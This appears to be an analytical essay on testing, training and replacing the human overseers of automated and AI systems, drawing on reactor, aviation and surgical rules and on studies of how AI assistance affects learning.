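Real faults are usually too rare for a test, so the examiner has to plant some. Bainbridge's operators could practise on faults that only the trainer knew about, and such faults can also serve as test questions if nobody has practised on them. To test people who check research by AI systems, Gan and Gan suggest planting a sign error or an unsuitable statistical test in analyses that experts have already verified. Without that verification, a reviewer who finds a real mistake in a supposedly clean case would be marked down for a false alarm.

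Planted cases measure how well people find the kinds of fault the examiner thought of. They may also overstate how well an overseer would do on the job. When half the recordings contain a fault, she expects to see one, and the students who searched for letters found more of them when the letters appeared more often. She may do worse on a shift that follows a year without faults.

At the skill level in Gan and Gan's example, a test with 100 faulty and 100 clean cases measures one person's d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. If her true d′ is 1.645, her score will usually fall between about 1.15 and 2.14. At a 5% false-alarm rate, those scores correspond to catching 31% to 69% of faults. Most of the uncertainty comes from the clean cases, because she will probably raise only about five false alarms, and one or two more or fewer would change her score a lot. With 400 clean cases, the standard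 error falls to 0.16.

The table below gives the figures for a team of six, each tested on a different set of 200 cases. The last column shows roughly how large a gap has to be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

| What the employer compares | Standard error of the gap in d′ | Gap that is probably real |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer with the required standard | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| One overseer with her own earlier score | 0.35 | 0.7 |
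| The team's average with the required standard | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| The team's average with its earlier average | 0.14 | 0.3 |

The employer can therefore learn a fair amount about the team but much less about its members. Even if all six were equally good, the best and worst scores would typically differ by about 0.6, the same gap as between someone who catches 62% of faults and someone who catches 38%. Ranking the members or setting their pay by such a test would mostly reward luck.

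Gradual decline is even harder to detect. In Gan and Gan's illustration, people lose 0.37 of their 2.46 units in one period without practice, which lowers d′ by about 0.12. That drop is too small to detect even in the team's average. At the same rate of loss, the decline would be detectable in the team's average after about three periods and in one person's scores after about eight.

An average can also hide a serious weakness, which matters because only one of the six is on watch at a time. A short test is enough to find someone who is very bad at a task. An overseer who can diagnose 90% of cooling faults has less than a 0.5% chance of failing three or more out of four. If she fails three or more, her employer should take her off solo watches and retrain her without waiting for another 196 cases.

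Testing uses some of the limited time available for practice. At five minutes each, 200 recordings take nearly 17 hours, over a third of the 48 hours a year that each overseer has for practice. The full simulated faults in that programme take longer, and each person diagnoses about 48 a year. If the team gets 80% of its 288 faults right, the employer knows the team's success rate to within about five percentage points and each person's to within about eleven. The instructor can collect these results with little extra work by recording the first attempt at every fault, before giving feedback. He should also include some sessions with no fault, without telling the overseers, so that he can check for false alarms.

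### The skill reserve

In Gan and Gan's example of a skill reserve, people lose 10% of their ability each period, and training that starts when the software fails takes four periods to help. The team must therefore make four rounds of decisions with the ability it already has, one immediately and one after each of the next three periods.

If the work requires an ability of 1 and the team starts with exactly 1, it has 0.9 in the second round, 0.81 in the third and 0.729 in the fourth. To have 1 left in the fourth round, it must start with

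1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

In general, the starting stock is the requirement divided by qᴸ⁻¹, where q is the share of ability that remains after each period and L is the number of periods before new training helps.

To keep meeting the 90% target, the team therefore has to start well above it. The requirement rises from 8.31 units to 11.4, which is enough to catch about 96% of errors at first. A team that started at exactly 90% would catch about 81% by the fourth round.

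These rates are hypothetical, and it is often too pessimistic to assume that people keep losing ability while the software is down, because they get practice from doing the work by hand again. The team also needs a smaller reserve if trainees are about to qualify, outside experts can arrive sooner, or the team can postpone its decisions.

The employer can estimate L from how long past trainees took to become competent. Estimating q requires repeated tests and records of how much each person practised between them. Chance errors in the scores make ability look less durable than it is, because people who scored high through luck tend to score lower the next time. Gan and Gan's remedy is to split each test into two halves and use one to correct for the errors in the other. With only six people, the estimate would still be very rough for several years, so a small employer should probably assume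 a faster loss than it estimates.

### Reactor operators

*Subpart F—Licenses*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), requires reactor operators to log time on shift, practise particular events and pass tests. To keep an active licence, an operator at a power reactor must perform the job on at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours on shift under another operator's direction before resuming, including a full tour of the plant and all the procedures for handing over a shift.

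The minimum of seven 8-hour shifts comes to 56 hours a quarter. If six people staff one seat around the clock, each works about 360 hours a quarter, so they would all far exceed the minimum. It matters for licence holders who spend most of their time on other work, such as training or management.

The practice requirements are more demanding. Nuclear plant operators must carry out 12 kinds of manoeuvre or emergency response every year and another 15 every two years, where these apply to their plant. The yearly ones include responding to a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power. The two-yearly ones include responding to a malfunction of an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction, the sort of failure that leaves an overseer in charge. Operators can use a simulator for whatever they can't do at the plant. These requirements resemble a minimum number of interventions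 of each kind, regardless of how often the plant goes wrong.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates reactors, may approve a programme that a plant develops through a "systems approach to training", which roughly means starting from an analysis of the job. An approved programme can replace the standard lectures, practice list and evaluations.

Every operator must also pass a written examination and an annual operating test, whichever programme the plant uses. In the operating test, they must show they can perform the necessary actions across a comprehensive sample of tasks. If they fail, the NRC may require more training, and evidence that they completed it, before they return to duty. The plant normally sets and marks these tests and certifies the results, but the NRC can ask for copies or give the tests itself.

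The NRC has proposed more flexible licensing of control-room staff (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the date for the final rule.

### Airline pilots and the 2016 audit

To fly a type of aircraft, a US airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in that type in the past 90 days, according to Gan and Gan. This keeps pilots familiar with the aircraft but requires very little flying by hand. The autopilot can take over soon after takeoff, ordinarily at 500 feet, and control the aircraft until it lands. In principle, a pilot could meet the requirement with a few minutes of manual flying every three months.

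In January 2013, the FAA issued an alert citing a rise in manual handling errors. It encouraged but did not require airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand, both in training and on ordinary flights.

Three years later, the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General published *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit based on visits to nine randomly selected airlines and the FAA offices that oversaw them. The FAA estimated that automation was in use for 90% of flying time, but it had no method for determining how often pilots flew by hand. It also had not determined whether airlines had increased manual flying since the alert, so it couldn't tell whether its main response to fading skill had changed anything.

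The auditors found a similar problem with monitoring, which is most of what an airline pilot now does. A 1994 NTSB study had found monitoring errors in 31 of 37 airline accidents, yet only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans the auditors reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring. FAA inspectors said they didn't know how to assess it beyond listening for the remarks that pilots must make aloud. Industry experts had suggested better methods, such as measuring whether a pilot notices a change in the autopilot's settings. Such a change is a planted fault, so an examiner could use d′ to score how well the pilot detects it.

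A 2013 rule required airlines to include monitoring in simulator sessions, but not to evaluate how well pilots monitored. Airlines had until 2019 to comply, so the audit describes how the FAA supervised them before the rule took full effect. Its findings may well be out of date, but they show that a regulator can recommend practice for years without recording whether anyone does it.

### The EU's AI Act and the ship code

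The EU's AI Act covers overseers in many more industries but regulates their skill in much less detail. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires that overseers have the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how overseers should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify that they could manage without an automated component.

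Article 4 concerns AI literacy, a general understanding of AI among staff who work with it. The EU weakened this duty in July 2026. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that employers must still take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but no longer have to guarantee that every individual reaches a certain level. A company could comply by offering a course that some staff fail to understand. The duty in Article 26 is stricter because it concerns the competence of the people who oversee the system.

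The same amendments, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed the rules on high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products already covered by EU safety law. Employers therefore have time to test their specialists before the duties apply, and in some cases before they automate the work.

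The international code for autonomous ships is strict about having one master at a time but much looser about training. Nautical Institute's *Maritime Safety at the IMO* (2026) reports that the existing international standards for training seafarers "may be considered" for jobs in remote operations centres. Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code* makes clear that it is up to each country's maritime administration to consider them. One flag state could test remote masters on recovering a drifting ship, while another could accept a conventional certificate and some months of monitoring screens.

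| Overseers | Practice they must log | Test of ability | What the rules leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reactor operators | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter, and usually a list of events | Annual operating test and a periodic written examination | Whether the plant's own tests are hard enough |
| US airline pilots | Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days | Must be tested and proficient in each aircraft they fly | How much they fly by hand |
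| Overseers of high-risk AI in the EU | None specified | None specified | How they keep their competence, and how anyone checks it |
| Remote ship operators | Largely up to each administration | Must show that they can do their job | Which training standards apply |

### Meeting the rules on paper

Regulators like to count hours because an inspector can check a logbook without knowing much about the work. Time on shift is also useful because an operator who has been on watch recently knows about the pump under repair and the valve that sticks, which a simulator may not show her. But a rule based on hours counts a quiet shift the same as one with an emergency. A reactor operator could satisfy it for all six years of a licence without dealing with a serious fault. The 40 hours of supervised work can also be uneventful, and the rule doesn't require a separate test afterwards.

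Senior operators get credit for an exercise on the list of events if they direct it while somebody else works the controls. This is reasonable if they would also direct in an emergency. But in a group of six who each watch alone, someone who always directs exercises may have to work the controls themselves.

Tests get closer to what an employer needs to know, but they can become a formality too. If the simulator has only ten faults, people will memorise them. If people know the test date, they can revise the week before and forget most of the material within months. The standard may also be too low, as it seems to have been for the airline whose weaker pilots had all just passed their licence check.

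A small group can reduce some of these problems at little expense. Planted cases come with an answer key, which leaves less room for leniency when a colleague marks the test. Two sites can exchange examiners. The employer can also choose test dates at random if someone else is free to take over the live system.

The pass mark needs to be higher than the job requires, because an overseer's skills can fade after a test and the automation may not fail until just before the next one. If she is tested annually and loses 2% of her ability each month, she must start at 1/0.98¹², or about 1.27 times what the job requires, to still be good enough twelve months later. Regular practice lowers that figure, which is a good reason to require practice as well as testing.

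Gan and Gan suggest that organisations borrow three requirements from the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided work, a periodic unaided test, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on how many errors people must catch rather than on hours. An employer under the EU's Act could do this without waiting for more detailed rules.

It would still need the logbook, because a test score doesn't show why an overseer failed. An overseer who fails after a year with hardly any practice needs more of it, but if she fails after completing all 48 hours, the employer should change what she practises before adding hours.

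## Where the next overseers come from

An overseer who keeps failing a test despite regular practice may never have had the skill it measures. Such cases should become more common as staff change. In 1983 Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of the former manual operators who now monitored them. Later operators could not be expected to have those skills, because they would never have run a plant by hand.

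Tsim and colleagues, who write about medical training, call the failure to acquire such a skill "never-skilling". They use "mis-skilling" for learning something flawed that passes for the real skill. Suppose the software at the chemical plant usually attributes a sudden drop in flow to a faulty sensor, and is usually right. A trainee who learns from it may assume that a faulty sensor is behind every sudden drop, and she will look competent until a failed pump causes one and she misdiagnoses it.

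An experienced overseer whose skill has faded may need only some practice to recover it, but a newcomer who never had the skill needs full training, which can take years. Newcomers' lack of skill is easy to miss while the veterans remain, because the veterans handle the hardest faults and raise the team's average test score.

### How routine work trains experts

According to *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020), until recently most people learned a job by watching an expert, helping with the easier parts, and then taking on harder ones under supervision. Employers seldom fund or manage this learning, because it happens during work that somebody has to do anyway. In a 2011 Accenture survey, only one in five workers had learned any new job skill through formal training in the previous five years. An employer that automates its junior work may therefore eliminate most of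 its training without noticing.

Software shows how quickly this can happen. Singh and colleagues report that by 2026 AI was generating about three-quarters of new code at Google, up from about half in late 2025, and engineers were approving it. An engineer who starts out approving AI-written code never gets the year of writing code by hand that prepared Sumner to supervise the Bun rewrite.

Beane describes a similar change in investment banking, which Callen Anthony of New York University studied. At one firm, senior partners interpreted company valuations that algorithms had helped to produce, while junior analysts just pulled the raw reports. One group ignored this arrangement and did the analysis together. The work was slower, and the juniors made mistakes that were hard to catch, but they learned the whole valuation process. They also discovered that software packages they had thought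 interchangeable sometimes gave valuations of the same company that differed by billions of dollars. Analysts who only fetched the data would probably have missed this discrepancy, which an overseer ought to catch.

### When the surgeon no longer needs an assistant

Matt Beane's main research was on surgeons. He spent two years comparing robotic surgery with traditional open surgery at five hospitals, watching 94 operations that lasted 478 hours in total. He then interviewed senior surgeons at 13 more teaching hospitals, along with trainees they considered high-performing or average.

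In open surgery, the senior surgeon can't do most of the work without a resident (a surgeon in training) working inside the patient too. In robotic surgery, the surgeon controls the robot's four arms alone from a console about 15 feet away. Beane (2018) explains in *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery* that residents either stood at the bedside removing smoke and fluid or watched from a second console. The robot isn't autonomous, so this isn't a study of oversight, but it shows how trainees can lose hands-on practice when a machine makes their help optional.

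Residents at these hospitals generally got a tenth to a twentieth of the operating time they would have had in open surgery, according to Robohub's *Beyond safety is robotic surgery sustainable*. The second console was supposed to let surgeons hand over control, but it made little difference. Surgeons are accountable for the patient's safety, so they were reluctant to give a beginner the controls for long. When they did hand over control, they often took it back after a slip, in front of everyone in the room. *Is Robotic Surgery Highlighting Critical Gaps in Resident Training?* (2018) also notes that the robot makes surgeons less dependent on assistants.

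Only a minority of residents became competent. In *Shadow Learning* (2018), Beane identifies three things they did, none of which was part of the approved training:

- They specialised in robotic surgery early, often in medical school, at the expense of general training.
- They rehearsed in their spare time with simulators and recorded operations. One resident watched an hour-long video about 200 times.
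- They found ways to operate near the limit of their ability with little supervision, for example under a surgeon who was officially in charge of several operations at once.

*Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (Surgrob, 2022), a reprint of an article by Beane, describes drawbacks to all three. The simulator often ran only on the real console, so residents had to stay into the evening to use it. Many of the recordings showed operations in which nothing went wrong. Operating without close supervision often broke hospital policy and presumably put patients at some risk.

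Early specialisation may have been the worst preparation for an emergency. If a surgeon using the robot accidentally cuts a vein, the team has to detach the robot quickly, open the patient and repair the damage by hand. Beane's evidence suggests that residents who specialised too early won't be ready to do this. They learned to use the robot but not to manage without it, as an overseer must when the automation fails.

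Small differences between residents also tended to grow, because surgeons gave more time at the console to those who already operated well. But every resident finished training legally allowed to perform robotic surgery, including those who had hardly done any.

Observation and interviews can't show how much each practice contributed to a resident's success. The most determined residents might have done well however they trained. Beane had finished the research by 2017, so hospitals may now train residents better.

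### Learning with an AI assistant

Experiments on AI assistants can show cause and effect more clearly, though they cover much shorter periods. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks using Trio, a library of Python code for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone was told to work as fast as possible, had up to 35 minutes, and then took a quiz without AI.

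In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17.) The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. More than half the participants had been coding for at least seven years, so general experience did not guarantee that they would learn something new while using AI.

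The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill an overseer most needs. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves, and Shen and Tamkin think these programmers learned by doing so.

They also watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted the people with AI into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
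|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with a question or two, then left the code to it | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

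The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as programmers without AI, while the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. The slowest group learned least, so time spent on the task was a poor guide to learning. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or more able. The groups are also tiny, so the 86% is weak evidence that having AI write the code first is the best method.

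The quiz came right after the tasks, so it didn't measure what people would remember months later. Anthropic expects greater harm to learning from AI agents, which need less input from the user than chat assistants do.

An employer could tell trainees to work without AI, but it would have to check that they did. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, 35% and then about 25% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. The researchers solved the problem by switching recruitment platforms and recording participants' screens.

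A larger experiment tested whether a better-designed assistant would do less harm. For *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues worked with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. In four 90-minute sessions, the pupils practised mathematics they had already covered in class. One group had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another had a tutor version, which used material from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The rest had only their textbooks and notes.

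KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than those without AI, but scored 17% worse on a later test without it. Pupils with the tutor version solved 127% more practice problems correctly and then did about as well on the test as those who had worked alone. The tutor's hints prevented the harm, but the extra success in practice produced no measurable gain in learning. An employer that judges its trainees by how much they get done with AI could easily overestimate how much they have learned.

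Some trials have found that using AI improves people's later performance without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes one by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants. Access to an assistant raised their later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had used the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who had it generate text lost their advantage once they no longer had access. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants in all, assistance lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who asked for solutions rather than hints.

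Most of these results suggest that trainees learn when they use AI to understand a task, and learn little when they use it to avoid the task. But in most of these studies, people chose how to use AI, so the best evidence that the type of help matters comes from the Turkish school experiment, which randomly assigned pupils to different versions of the AI. None of these experiments followed a beginner through the years it takes to become an expert.

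### The supply of beginners

Employers may also hire fewer beginners. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. But Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to a November 2026 report by Head Topics. In Canada, hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible.

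Neither finding is strong evidence about skill. An employer with six overseers might need one recruit every two years, and it can probably find one even in a poor market for graduates. It will have more trouble finding one with several years of junior experience, because other employers may have automated the jobs that used to provide that experience.

### Giving trainees work they can almost do

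In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind propose a way to preserve some of this experience. The paper is mainly about how AI agents should divide tasks among themselves and people. By default, a system that assigns these tasks would give agents the easy, narrow ones that juniors learn from. Tomašev and colleagues would have the system track each junior's progress and assign them tasks at the edge of their ability. An agent would work alongside the junior, supplying a template or a partly finished solution, and give less help as the junior improved. They prefer this to having juniors watch agents work.

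At the chemical plant, a trainee might start by diagnosing simulated cooling faults with a list of possible causes on the screen. Once she reliably found the right cause, the software would remove the list. Later it would add misleading alarms to the faults, and eventually she would handle minor faults on the live plant with an overseer beside her.

The trainee should not decide alone when she is ready for each step. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students working with simulated patients, in which 95% to 98% overestimated their performance. Speed is also a poor guide, because a trainee with too much help will look quick. The plant could test her regularly without the software's help, and reduce that help only when she passes.

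Tomašev and colleagues propose this but report no trial of it. Some employers already use parts of the idea. Singh and colleagues mention institutions that require people to handle a minimum number of cases without AI before they get access to it, and others that grant access in stages. The oil company Shell requires early-career staff to frame a problem before they use AI. These examples show that such rules are workable, but not that they produce better experts. The closest thing to a test is the tutor in the Turkish school, and pupils who used it did only as well as those who had no AI. That test covered a few sessions of schoolwork, so it is weak evidence about a training programme that lasts years.

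The main burden of training falls on the experts. A trainee works more slowly than an overseer and makes more mistakes. An expert has to watch, explain, and let her struggle for a while before stepping in. Overseers who must answer for the outcome have the same reason as Beane's surgeons to keep the controls. An employer that wants them to teach should therefore set aside the time, agree which mistakes a trainee may make, and accept some lost output.

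Suppose each trainee needs ten hours a week of an expert's undivided attention for 46 weeks a year. Two trainees would need 920 hours a year, or half of a full-time post. The six overseers in the earlier example have about 1,560 hours a year left after staffing their seat, covering absences and handovers, and running their own practice programme, so they have enough time to teach two people. If one overseer leaves before a replacement is ready, the other five have no time left for teaching, so training stops when the group most needs a new member.

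### Replacing one expert every two years

An employer can avoid that trap by training replacements before anyone leaves. Suppose one of the six overseers leaves every two years, and a replacement takes four years to train. The number of trainees it needs at any time is the number of departures per year multiplied by the years of training:

0.5 × 4 = 2

The employer takes on a new trainee every two years. Training takes four years, so there are always two trainees. The employer therefore pays eight people to keep six experts, which managers may see as overstaffing.

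If recruitment starts only after each resignation, every vacancy lasts four years. A second overseer leaves two years into the first vacancy, and from then on the group is always two short. The remaining four couldn't staff the seat around the clock even if they never took a holiday, practised or taught.

Two trainees are enough only if departures are regular and everyone qualifies. If a third of trainees fail at the end of the four years, the employer needs three in training at once. If departures are random but still average one every two years, at least three overseers have about a one in three chance of leaving in any four-year period, while only two trainees qualify. Retirements are easier to predict, but if the employer hired all six overseers when the plant opened, several may retire together. Trainees may also leave for a rival soon after they qualify.

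Trainees also compete with the experts for live experience. If the plant needs 12 interventions a year and the two trainees together lead three of them, with an expert alongside, each trainee will lead about six in four years. If four kinds of fault are equally common, that is one or two of each. Each expert's average falls from two interventions a year to 1.5. So most of the training has to take place in a simulator. Surgeons told Beane that their simulators included too few of the ways errors can multiply during an operation. An instructor at the plant could correct this by letting a trainee's wrong decision play out, so that she has to recover from it.

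If all six current overseers once ran the plant by hand, and they leave one at a time, the last will be gone in 12 years. After that, everyone who teaches will have learned the job on the automated plant. Before the former manual operators leave, trainees could record them working through old faults and label each step and the reason for it. Some of the surgical residents made annotated recordings like this, and Beane found that the labelling itself helped them learn.

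## When it is better not to rely on human takeover

Recruiting, training and testing overseers for decades is expensive, and an employer could reasonably ask why it shouldn't build a machine that needs no rescue instead. This is the most serious objection to the argument for deliberate practice, partly because it accepts most of that argument:

1. People who rarely take over lose the skill to do so.
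2. Practice slows the loss, but it costs money every year and never makes people fully reliable.
3. Engineers can often build an automatic fallback, which doesn't get bored, forget or resign.
4. Money spent on practice is not available for that fallback.
5. Therefore the employer should stop relying on human takeover and spend the money on the machine.

The first two premises are well supported. Even the very experienced airline pilots in Casner's simulator mishandled instrument faults.

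Redesigning a system to remove the need for human takeover makes more financial sense when many machines share the design. The practice programme for six overseers took about a quarter of a full-time post, or about $50,000 a year if a post costs $200,000. Suppose a redesign costs $10 million and lasts 20 years. For a single plant, that is $500,000 a year, ten times the cost of practice. If ten plants share the design, each pays $50,000 a year, the same as practice, and also saves on training successors. The case for redesign is therefore much stronger for cars and mass-produced reactors than for a one-off plant.

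The redesign also has to end the reliance on human takeover. If it only makes interventions rarer, the employer has spent the money and still relies on people, who now get even less practice. Frizell and Weir's advice against short-notice takeover addresses this situation.

### When people make a good machine worse

An overseer can also do harm by overruling a machine that is right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI did separately and together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

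Where the AI was better alone, adding people lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. Where people were better alone, the combination beat them by 0.46. One research team found both patterns using the same procedure and equally accurate AI:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

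Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule it. Combinations of people and AI did worst when people had to choose among fixed options, as an overseer does when she approves or refuses a request. Having the AI explain its answers or state its confidence made no significant difference.

These results support the objection for routine decisions that a machine makes better than its overseer. AI has improved a lot since mid-2023, so it probably now outperforms people at more tasks. The results are much weaker evidence about human takeover, which is needed when the AI fails, because the AI was working in these experiments. Average accuracy also treats all errors alike, so an overseer who lowers it could still be worth having if she prevents a catastrophic error.

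People may also have done badly because they had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*. The typical study was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether people had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback. Humans and AI together tended to do worse than the better of the two alone without feedback (by 0.17) and slightly better with it (by 0.12), though neither figure is clearly different from zero.

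The gap was wider where the AI explained its answers: 0.31 worse without feedback and 0.30 better with it. None of the experiments varied only the feedback, so Berger and colleagues can't show that it caused the improvement. It plausibly did, though, because an overseer who never finds out whether her overrides were right can't learn when to override.

A newer experiment, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams that tried to reproduce published social science findings. Teams with AI assistance did better than teams led by AI, but no better than teams without it. The researchers seem to have been better at this task than the AI, so under the earlier pattern, combining the two should have improved on researchers alone. That pattern may not hold for every task.

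### What can replace takeover

The right fallback depends on how fast a failure develops and whether the process is safe once it stops. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. If the process can keep running safely for several minutes, operators can work out what is happening and shut it down themselves. If a failure takes only seconds and gives no warning, as in some nuclear reactors, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary whatever it cost, and that nobody should build the process if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. The objection to relying on human takeover is right for failures this fast, because no amount of practice would let a person respond in time.

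Whether stopping is cheaper than extra practice depends on the cost of each shutdown. If the chemical plant replaced each of its 12 yearly interventions with a shutdown that cost $20,000 in lost production, it would lose $240,000 a year, less than the $300,000 cost of extra practice in the earlier example. At $100,000 a shutdown, it would lose $1.2 million a year.

An automatic shutdown also has to detect the fault. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to correct. For example, a controller might keep opening a valve to offset a leak in a pipe. The flow looks normal until the valve is fully open, and then the flow drops sharply. The plant needs a separate alarm for unusual valve movements, even while the flow is normal.

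An aircraft in flight needs a backup that can keep it flying, which is much harder to build than an off switch. The backup needs sensors, power and controls that survive whatever disabled the first system. A warship may also need this kind of backup after battle damage.

A car that pulls over by itself is an easier case, because it only has to steer and brake for a short time. But it must first detect that something is wrong. The Uber car in Tempe never identified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian, so an instruction to stop when its classification was uncertain might not have saved her. The car also needs a place to stop that is safe for other people, and Waymo's cars did not always find one during the San Francisco power cut.

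#### A second automated check

Gan and Gan point out that a second automated checker may leave little need for a human reserve. In an example from their detection model, trained people catch 50% of errors when the checker fails, with false alarms on 5% of clean cases. If the organisation stops training them and buys a second checker as good as the first, that checker has a squared d′ of 6.25, and people without specialised training add 0.25. The total of 6.5 gives a d′ of 2.55, so with the same false-alarm rate the organisation would catch about 82% of errors, compared with 50% for the trained people.

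This assumes that the second checker keeps working when the first one fails. If the same fault disables both, untrained people catch only about 13%. When a share *s* of failures affects both checkers, average detection is

82% × (1 − s) + 13% × s

which falls below the experts' 50% once *s* exceeds about 46%. The second checker is therefore the better choice on average even if it shares a good many of the first one's failures. But it leaves almost no protection in the shared ones, and these may be the most dangerous. Two checkers from the same supplier might both stop working after one bad update.

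People can also share a fault with a machine. Gan and Gan give the example of a human reviewer and a second AI model that both rely on the same incorrect reference material. An employer that wants independent checks has to look at the data, suppliers and assumptions behind each check, whether human or automated.

#### Waiting, and stopping more

Postponing decisions can also remove the need for a reserve. A software company can usually hold back an ordinary update until its checker is working again, but it can't delay a fix for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. The company therefore needs to know in advance how long each kind of decision can wait, and how long it takes to restore the checker or bring in outside experts.

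A system that can't postpone everything can hold back more of the doubtful cases. In Gan and Gan's simulation, accepting false alarms on 20% of clean cases instead of 5% would raise detection from 21.5% to 50.6% even for the experts whose skill had faded most. But the backlog of sound updates that somebody has to clear then grows quickly.

### A reactor that needs no rescue

A new US rule, Part 53, sets out in detail when a nuclear plant can do without human intervention in an emergency. The NRC announced it on 25 March 2026, according to Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes a New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*. It took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Companies can still choose to apply under the older rules, which require logged shifts and annual tests.

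Part 53 divides plants into two classes. An "interaction-dependent" plant may rely on its operators to limit the consequences of an accident, while a "self-reliant" plant may not. eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* gives five criteria for the self-reliant class, which amount to the following:

- The plant meets its safety criteria without counting on human action to limit an accident.
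- The risk assessment confirms this for the accidents it analyses.
- No function required for safety depends on a person.
- Credible human errors can't disable the safety features, and equipment failures don't create a need for manual operation.
- The plant needs no important human action to have adequate defence in depth, meaning enough layers of protection in case one fails.

The fourth criterion matters because people can still cause accidents at a plant designed to stay safe without their help. If a plant doesn't meet this criterion, a maintenance worker who closes the wrong valve could disable the automatic fallback long before anyone needs it.

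#### The operators who remain

A self-reliant plant still has operators. Under eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators*, each holds a general licence because of their job and doesn't have to apply to the NRC for it. The NRC can suspend an operator's licence if they break the rules or endanger the plant. The table compares these operators with those at interaction-dependent plants, based on the rule and the NRC's explanation of it.

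| | Interaction-dependent plant | Self-reliant plant |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Individual, renewed every six years | General, for as long as the person holds the job |
| Medical examination | Every two years | None required |
| Requalification examination | At least every 24 months | At an interval the plant proposes and the NRC approves |
| NRC review of each initial examination | Before the plant gives it | None, but the NRC approves the examination programme |
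| Can simulator work count towards staying proficient? | No | Yes |

eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* sets out the training. Operators must work the controls of the plant or a sufficiently realistic simulator, and pass an initial examination. Anyone who fails the later requalification examination must stop work until they have completed any necessary retraining and passed a retake. The plant also needs a programme that keeps operators proficient and familiar with its current state, and that restores proficiency when they lose it.

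These operators also have considerable authority. According to eCFR, they must be able to start a reactor shutdown immediately from wherever they are working, evaluate emergency conditions, direct maintenance staff and notify the authorities. A plant must have enough of them to monitor its fuelled reactors continually. In an emergency, it may depart from its licence terms to protect the public if no action within those terms would clearly protect people as well, but an operator must approve the departure first.

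#### The NRC's answers to critics

One public commenter on the draft rule considered the simulator requirements too burdensome for operators with no safety function (NRC, 2026). The NRC kept these requirements, along with the periodic examinations, because it wanted to verify that operators retain the knowledge their licence requires.

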